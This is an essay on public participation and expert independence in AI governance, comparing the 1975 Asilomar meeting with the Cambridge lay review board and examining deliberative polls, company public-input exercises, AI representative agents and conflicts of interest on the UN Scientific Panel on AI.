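In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with this "recombinant DNA" until somebody had assessed the dangers.

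The following February, about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg chose the final guest list himself. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that biologists should not make these decisions without the public, but the conference never formally discussed it. When a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, they became more determined to settle the matter themselves.

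On the last morning they voted that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards, although they agreed that some experiments should wait. Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording, but only four or five people voted against it. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

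The guests were among the best molecular biologists in the world, but this did not make them experts on epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling bacteria that cause epidemics. They admitted sheepishly that they probably had too little.

### The Cambridge review board

In June 1976 a local newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a laboratory for this research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the pause by three months.

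The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. In City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

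Sullivan chose nine residents instead. One of them, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The other eight included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, and a specialist in infectious diseases. They could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports.

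The city gave the board two months, but the board took about five. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH's guidelines, with some additional rules. The council adopted nearly all their recommendations the next month. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, then joined the unanimous vote for the board's rules when the ban failed.

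| | Asilomar, 1975 | Cambridge, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists | Eight voting residents, none of them in this field |
| Who chose them | Berg | The city manager |
| Time spent | Three and a half days | 75 hours of testimony, 25 of deliberation |
| Pause | About seven months, worldwide and voluntary | Six months, in one city |
| Verdict | Resume most experiments, with safeguards | Allow the research under federal rules and some local ones |
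| Effect | Interim federal rules | A city ordinance |

### How well the board judged

The board wanted Harvard and MIT to strengthen their safety committees and monitor whether experimental organisms escaped. It also wanted the city to set up a permanent committee to oversee the research. The resulting rules gave laboratory technicians seats on the universities' committees and required specific safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. The board also asked the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to private companies and to keep a register of people who worked with recombinant DNA, so that researchers could detect illnesses that took years to appear.

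These are sensible additions, and the register addressed a gap in the NIH guidelines, which dealt mainly with short-term dangers. Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher who sat on the board, wrote that its members noticed that scientists often supported claims of safety with analogies and assumptions instead of data. Scientists on both sides praised the board's work, including George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department.

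People disagree about how much difference the board made. The Harvard Crimson calls the board's rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, while *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) calls them significantly stricter. Biologists could run much the same experiments under either set of rules, but the board's rules gave more influence to technicians who worried about an accident.

Fifteen years after Asilomar, none of the dangers debated there had appeared. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines, thinks it unfair to judge the conference by this, since nobody could have known it at the time. The same applies to the board, whose members could not know that the research would prove safe. They reached a verdict close to the experts' without simply accepting what the experts told them. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. *Novel Technologies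 and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives public participation some of the credit, because it built trust. That may be partly true, but a city with both Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the industry anyway.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks people at the time both exaggerated and underestimated the danger. They argued about accidents and, in his view, completely ignored the possibility that somebody would use the technique to make a weapon. Including more laypeople would not necessarily have corrected that omission, because nearly everyone in the debate was thinking about leaks.

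The comparison with Asilomar is slightly too generous to the board, which could start from finished guidelines and look for faults, while the scientists had to invent a system of safeguards. The board's success also doesn't show that any eight residents would have done as well. Sullivan picked people with experience of public life, and one of them knew more about infectious disease than some of the Asilomar panellists. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, warned that other cities could not count on such a good selection. They also thought the board needed the local scientists who opposed the research. Without them, members would have heard only one side's experts and had little chance of finding the weak points.

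A lay board on AI would need similar help. Plenty of AI researchers would testify against a frontier lab, but most of them have not seen its unreleased models, whereas Harvard's critics could read the university's plans for its laboratory.

### Polls and deliberation

The members of the Cambridge board spent about a hundred hours on one question, while someone answering an opinion poll may spend ten seconds. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI. Austin also reports that 63 per cent favoured a pause in "AI development and data center construction" to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

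These majorities are large enough that better questions would probably not reverse all of them, but the wording makes it unclear what people support. The pause combines two things, so someone who dislikes the data centre at the end of her road could support it without having any view on AI models. More people also favour a pause than favour regulation, which is odd because the government would presumably have to regulate to impose one.

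Deliberative polling is meant to show what people would think about an issue if they had time to consider it. Organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, who developed the method, directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as industry partners, and academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. In discussion they became more open to these uses if there were safeguards,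 such as the user approving an action before the agent takes it. An ordinary poll might have recorded only that people did not want an agent to handle their money, but a company designing such an agent learns much more from hearing what would change their minds.

The effect on products is less clear. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings and recommends the forum as a blueprint for further discussion, but does not mention any product that Meta changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results confirmed the importance of what her company was already working on, which is not evidence that the forum changed anything.

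A month earlier, the lab had held another deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which regulates algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 who did not deliberate. The control groups matter because opinions can shift for other reasons. If a scandal about an algorithm had broken that week, both groups would have become more hostile, and only the difference between them would show the effect of deliberation.

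Samples this small produce rough estimates. A random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so if 60 per cent of them supported a rule, support across Colorado could plausibly be from 46 to 74 per cent. The national sample has a margin of about seven points.

Even a perfect deliberative poll has a political weakness. It measures the opinions of people who have studied the subject, but politicians are elected by voters who haven't. If the two groups disagree, a senator who follows the deliberators may lose her seat.

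### What AI companies have asked the public

#### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's statements online and could add their own. Saffron Huang and colleagues turned the popular statements into principles and trained a model on them, as they described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well at mathematics and language.

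Anthropic did not put that model on sale, but it later added a principle on disability rights, taken from the exercise, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The effect was small but is unusually easy to trace.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run international surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that this is not a representative poll. But if the figure is even roughly right, some of the people whom organisers hope to involve in governing AI would be happy to let it make political decisions for them.

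#### OpenAI's Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether they agreed with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each person looked at between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, all without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

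The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much people agree with the text. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so where the Spec was vague, the model's rankings may have reflected what people usually like. Participants also had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they had meant.

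Neither company's exercise involved much deliberation. Participants gave their opinions separately, and nobody had to answer another participant's objection. OpenAI admits that this matters, because people judged each answer in isolation. Someone might reasonably want a chatbot to write her a persuasive political message, and see the problem only when another participant pointed out that a propagandist could request a million of them.

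#### Citizens' assemblies

The Swiss university EPFL organised a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The country's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 40 members were chosen at random to reflect the diversity of the population. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that the members produced 20 proposals, mostly about privacy, transparency and human control. The organisers had also surveyed 734 residents beforehand. They describe the report as a guide for policymakers, who have no obligation to follow it.

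Other countries may hold their own assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly among its 85 recommendations on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. A 2026 report recommends that the British government set up a permanent one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would be far more ambitious than any of these.

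The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) argues that randomly selected people have a record of good decisions even in highly technical areas, and points to Sciencewise, a publicly funded British programme. It adds that organisers mostly give them questions about values and politics, after a period of learning from experts. This makes the record hard to judge, because no later event shows whether a group weighed privacy against convenience correctly, as it would if a forecaster had predicted a test result.

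### AI agents that stand in for people

Few people can spend a hundred hours on every decision about AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could take part in deliberations on people's behalf. Their agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round. A separate AI system drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion continues.

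The researchers first simulated 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, and the simulated participants always agreed at the earliest opportunity. Real people seldom do, so the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable trade-offs, in which the group had to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

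They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one she wanted. Suppose she wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, and subtracting it from 100 gives a match of 80 out of 100.

In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Agents also did better if they spoke later or ran on one of Anthropic's models. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. The factors that helped have little to do with the quality of an argument, and a well-informed user could exploit some of them.

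#### What 746 people preferred

The researchers then recruited Americans through an online survey company, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Each of them helped set three budgets in three different ways. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant, then took the participant's place in the discussion. In the third, an AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

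People most liked taking part themselves. When they compared all three processes at the end, on a scale of one to ten, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, their own agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1. By these ratings, agents closed only a little over half of the gap between the single model and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process.

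Participants in the experiment's direct discussions talked to machines, so it did not compare agents with a real citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, half preferred to take part themselves and half preferred to send an agent. Some enjoyed avoiding harsh debate, but one complained that the agent had been "steamrolled".

The study measured how people felt about the process, not whether the budgets were good. There is some reason to worry about their quality, because every agent in the human experiment ran on the same Google model, and earlier research found that agents assigned different politics drift towards their model's own views as they argue. A thousand such agents might represent a thousand people less well than they appear to, much as a thousand voters with the same misleading evidence judge little better than one.

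Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious use of agents to amplify what people say, and warn against using them to replace people. People who learn how to prompt an agent could gain unfair influence, and 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about this. A person who sends an agent also misses the chance to change her own mind through discussion. Participants moved their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. That difference is small, but the discussions were short, and members of an assembly that meets for several weekends would miss much more discussion if they sent agents.

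The researchers think agents would have one advantage over human assemblies: they could discuss confidential information, such as test results for an unreleased model, without passing it on to the people they represent. The researchers did not test this. People would also have to trust a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it, which is already the problem with leaving such decisions to insiders.

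### Participation without power

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when the people in charge remain free to ignore what they hear. Critics of AI companies make the same complaint. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026), Mushkani adds that organisers can limit what participants are able to express before anyone decides whether to listen.

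One of his examples is a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped to train a model that generates pictures of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared thousands of pairs of images. Many comparisons came out neutral, but the training method required a winner and a loser. A neutral answer could mean that two squares looked equally safe or that nobody can judge safety from a picture, and the method could not take account of the difference. People preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's more often than not. But choosing between two pictures gave participants no way to object to judging safety from pictures at all.

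The exercises run by AI companies are open to similar criticism. OpenAI asked which of four answers people preferred, and Stanford's industry forum asked how companies should use AI agents. Anthropic let participants propose their own principles, but only for a chatbot it had already decided to build. Nobody asked participants whether the companies should slow down, although the polls suggest that many Americans would like to discuss this.

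Companies can reasonably defend keeping some control, since adopting every popular suggestion might do real harm. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, considered whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation, a risk participants could not have seen from a single conversation. But the reviewers also considered which products were already under way, which meant weighing the company's convenience against the public's wishes. If companies published each rejected proposal with the reason for rejecting it, outsiders could tell which rejections were meant to prevent harm and which were for the company's convenience.

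Governments can also ignore an assembly's advice. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a French citizens' assembly's climate proposals "without filter", but the law that followed weakened many of them. But in 2017 an Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

Cambridge, where a lay board's advice became law within weeks, is still the best reply to the charge of tokenism. The board had no more formal power than the Swiss assembly, since the council could have ignored its report. But the council was an elected body with authority over the laboratories, and it had asked for the report because it did not know what to do. It had also stopped the riskier experiments until the board finished, so Harvard's scientists had a strong reason to turn up, answer questions and show residents around their laboratories.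 AI companies kept selling their products while their participants deliberated, and would have lost little if the participants had never reached a conclusion.

Even in Cambridge, officials chose the question. Sullivan asked the board to consider public health, which left out the issues Park and Thacher thought were central, namely who would profit from genetic engineering and whether anyone should alter human genes. The board's members seem to have felt restricted, because in their report they called for a much wider debate and wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". But a narrow question is also easier to settle. Eight people with different backgrounds were able to agree unanimously on how to run a laboratory safely, when they might have argued for years about the future of the human species.

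## Whether broader panels are independent

The health commissioner on the Cambridge board gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Such conflicts are harder to keep off a panel of AI experts, because technology companies employ many of them and fund much of the others' research. A panel with members from dozens of countries could therefore still be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it should be judging.

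The broadest panel so far is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created to give all governments the same evidence.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, but may not prescribe policy. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that negotiators tightened several of these rules,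 including the one on disclosure, late in the talks.

The resolution does not specify what should happen after someone discloses a conflict of interest. Its limit on employers stops any one company from taking three seats, but twenty companies could still fill the panel with two employees each.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the applicants. Guterres then recommended 40, about one in 65, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026. UN officials therefore had far more influence than most governments over who got a seat.

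The members hold 37 nationalities, and 19 members are women. By nationality, eight come from Africa, ten from Asia, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from eastern Europe, and 15 from the UN's group of western European and other states, which includes the United States and Australia. Their workplaces are less varied. Half of the African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and ten members work mainly for American universities or companies, although only two are American.

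The members' disciplines are even less varied. Judging by the biographies in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, 32 of the 40 work mainly in computer science, AI or data science. The other eight are two physicists, a philosopher, a journalist, a scholar of children's rights online, a former chief economist, someone who trained as a physician and a specialist in AI governance. These counts are approximate, since the economist now runs AI products and several of the computer scientists study AI's effects on society. But the list has no historian, anthropologist or accident investigator.

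The panel's subject matter is much broader than its membership. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains:

- advances in AI science
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

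Each domain had a working group, and members joined the ones they thought suited them best. Only eight members came from outside computing, so computer scientists probably drafted much of the material on economics and democracy.

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly in June that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). That ease is some evidence that governments were not steering the members from their countries. It is weaker evidence that the conclusions are right, because people may agree easily when they trained in the same field.

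### Legitimacy and credibility

Governments are more likely to act on a scientific report if they helped shape it, but readers are less likely to trust it if governments could change the findings. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) calls this the central dilemma for any body that connects science to policy. The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), deals with it by having governments help set the questions and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

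The AI panel has no such arrangement, and governments disagreed about whether it should. Developing countries wanted some role for governments in guiding the panel and more involvement in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence it. This account of the disagreement comes from Oweke, who represented the developing countries in the negotiations.

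Both sides had reasonable fears. A government that can choose an expert may choose an obedient one. But without a formal role for every government, influence may go to whoever has the most money or the best-known universities, which usually means rich countries.

Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should make decisions or who should write its rules. Oweke concludes that writing the rules falls to the co-chairs and vice-chairs, whereas in the climate panel all the member governments decide the rules together. The AI panel's leaders were therefore writing the rules that would bind them while producing their first report.

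Governments have kept some power over the panel. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during a review in 2027, and some governments pay for its work. Oweke adds that governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the panel's secretariat, because UN bodies compete for money and influence. The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

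### Disputed seats

The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which forced the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected to the panel itself, which its delegate called a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee because of his links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The official list describes the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank, which also develops AI models. Whether his job affects his judgement can only be inferred.

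Four other members work for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke doubts the panel can avoid industry influence with these four on it, and notes that critics have accused some of the companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. Several other members founded or help run smaller businesses. None of the 40 is listed as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic.

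How much four people out of 40 could change depends on how the panel decides. If the panel averaged its members' estimates of some danger, and the four said zero while everyone else said 20 per cent, the average would fall only to 18 per cent. But if all 40 had to agree on each sentence, a single member could insist on weaker wording. The disclaimer in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that nobody has to endorse every point. This suggests a rule somewhere between averaging and unanimity, but the disclaimer does not define how broad the consensus had to be.

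Company employees do not seem to have softened the report, since its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Ressa told governments that consensus pushes a text towards the centre, so they should read the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is accurate only if the members who disagreed with the text thought it understated the risks. A member who thought the report alarmist would presumably call it a ceiling. Readers cannot tell how many members held either view.

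### The allegations of September 2026

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). On 25 September, the British newspaper Byline Times accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

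A panel described as independent can still include experts with conflicts of interest. An organisation that asks 40 experts to declare their interests should expect to find some conflicts, and it can admit this without admitting that they changed a finding. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal (stepping aside from a particular matter). He considers this a good example of how to manage conflicts. The UN's *FAQ* confirms the duty to disclose but does not name any conflict or recusal, so outsiders cannot check how well the system worked.

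At least one tie of the kind that Byline Times described was already public. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The claim that these links made the panel kinder to Anthropic or OpenAI is an inference, and the panel's severe warnings count against it.

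Donors might also influence a panel through their choice of which researchers to fund. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have both spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes, so researchers who share that concern are more likely to get their money. If this has any effect on the panel, it is probably to increase the attention it gives to catastrophe. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) observes that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as some of the panel's most prominent members do in their own research. The paper does not question those members' integrity. But without an explanation of how the panel ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether it emphasised catastrophe because the evidence justified it or because of who its members were.

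The panel's funding is only partly documented. Tucker and colleagues report that the money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions or its members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues write that this is "not evidence of capture", only a reason for fuller disclosure. Their own article shows how common such ties are. One of its authors sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the site that published it has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts are disclosed below the article.

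Even a panel with no financial ties would depend on companies for evidence. As Tucker and colleagues point out, the report warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but it also relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. If a lab's tests make a model look safer than it is, an honest panel may repeat the mistake.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train the systems. That definition would suit a company that wanted to avoid blame, but a computer scientist might write the same one because she is used to describing systems rather than the firms that make them.

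### The International AI Safety Report

The UN panel's predecessor began in 2023, when the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching what became the International AI Safety Report (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Bengio chaired that project too and, according to Kahl, could decide what the report would cover, who would write it and who would serve as senior advisers. He cannot choose his colleagues on the UN panel, whose members elected him and Ressa.

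For the January 2025 edition, thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an expert advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed drafts.

Bengio had enough power as chair to pick people who agreed with him, but he did not do that, or at least not consistently. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, both contributed to the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition also recorded disagreement. It reported that some experts find it implausible that people might lose control of AI, others think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The UK government described an earlier, interim version as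 highlighting areas of dissent. A policymaker learns more from this than from "broad consensus", but still does not learn how many experts held each view or who employed them.

The two projects are not fully independent. Besides Bengio, the UN panel's Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on the 2025 edition. If the two projects reach the same conclusion, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

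Kahl raises a related concern about money. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would pay £720,000, without a competition, to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. It chose Mila because the report needed staff who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but a minister did not say whether they would publish even a summary of their assessment. LawZero also won a grant of up to £697,756 from a British research programme while Bengio sat on the programme's advisory board. The board had no role in choosing grants, and the money went to LawZero, not to Bengio.

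Kahl says he is raising these questions for the institutions, not making allegations against Bengio. He argues that each institution checks its own decision, but none has to show that it considered how one person's roles affect one another. Governments repeatedly choose Bengio because he is eminent, and each appointment makes him look more eminent to the next government. Even if every choice is sensible, governments may end up relying on one person's judgement in several places.

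### Keeping the knowledge without the vote

A panel could exclude everyone with industry ties, but the effect would depend on what counts as a tie. Removing the four employees of large American companies would leave the UN panel with 36 members and plenty of technical skill. Removing everyone who had ever accepted a company's money would do far more damage. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, among computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. A panel without such people might misread technical evidence, which would give companies an easy excuse to ignore the panel.

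Employees may contribute less inside knowledge than this objection assumes. Someone at Google DeepMind probably can't tell a UN panel about an unreleased model without breaking her contract. She can still explain why a test result is misleading, or which safeguards engineers switch off when they are in a hurry, but she could give that valuable information as a witness rather than as a panel member.

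The World Health Organization's cancer research agency has used a version of this arrangement for years. When it assesses whether a chemical causes cancer, it can invite specialists who have important knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They answer questions at the meeting but do not write the text about the cancer evidence or help decide the verdict. The UN panel could do the same, since its founding resolution allows it to consult outside experts. Companies would still have a voice elsewhere at the UN. Common Dreams reports that a separate UN commission on AI includes the head of Amazon and has the chief executive of Salesforce as a co-chair.

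The case for excluding experts with industry conflicts is strongest where a panel has power over companies. The European Union's scientific panel on AI advises officials who enforce the AI Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that the European Commission cannot manage industry conflicts there, because AI companies have spent years building influence in universities and think tanks. It also warns that a company could overturn a decision in court by showing that the panel was not impartial. The UN panel cannot fine anyone, so a conflicted member would do less harm there. But the panel still needs people to believe its findings, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine the work of a fully competent panel.

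### Disclosure, recusal, dissent and money

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, and Tucker and colleagues describe how other bodies do it. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend a system close to the European agency's for the UN panel, because the panel itself warns about concentrated power.

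But disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Scientists on a public panel have reputations to protect, so they may behave better than the advisers in the experiment, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on a signed declaration alone.

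Recusal deals with the conflict directly, and it works best on narrow questions. A Microsoft employee could step aside from a report on OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake. But all the big companies have an interest in the answers to broad questions, such as whether safeguards are keeping pace with capabilities, and their employees would have to miss much of the panel's work. Recusal is even harder to apply to convictions. Bengio has argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but a rule that kept him away from that subject would waste the knowledge of one of the panel's best-informed members.

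Published dissent suits that kind of disagreement better, because a member writes down her reasons and others can judge them without deciding whether her opinion comes from her evidence, her salary or her temperament. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to present competing views with the basis for each, and to explain how it handles minority positions. A government looking for an excuse to do nothing could quote the one member who saw no danger, but the panel could reduce this risk by saying how many members supported each view. Publishing dissent doesn't help when everyone on the panel shares the same bias, because then nobody dissents.

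The remaining remedy is to separate the panel from its funders. At the June briefing, according to UN Transcripts, Bengio asked governments to pay for more meetings like the one the panel had held in Madrid. Spain, which had helped to negotiate the founding resolution, was already a donor. This may be harmless, but it is awkward for scientists to ask for money from governments whose policies their next report may criticise. Tucker and colleagues propose a pooled fund, so that no donor can tie its money to a particular piece of work. They also want a firewall between the scientists and the UN's digital office. If donors committed money for several years at a time, none could cut its support immediately after an unwelcome finding. The money would still come from governments and foundations with their own interests, but each would have less power over what the panel writes.

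## Speed against inclusion

Almost everything that makes a panel broad or trustworthy takes time to arrange, including declarations of interest, published dissents and pooled funds. Some people who want a small group to decide would accept that wider consultation improves decisions, but they object that the improved decisions would come too late.

### The argument from urgency

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. If the trend holds, it will grow about tenfold in a year. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so by the end of a year-long consultation that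 began today, models would manage tasks of up to about 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The consultation's members would have spent much of the year learning about weaker models.

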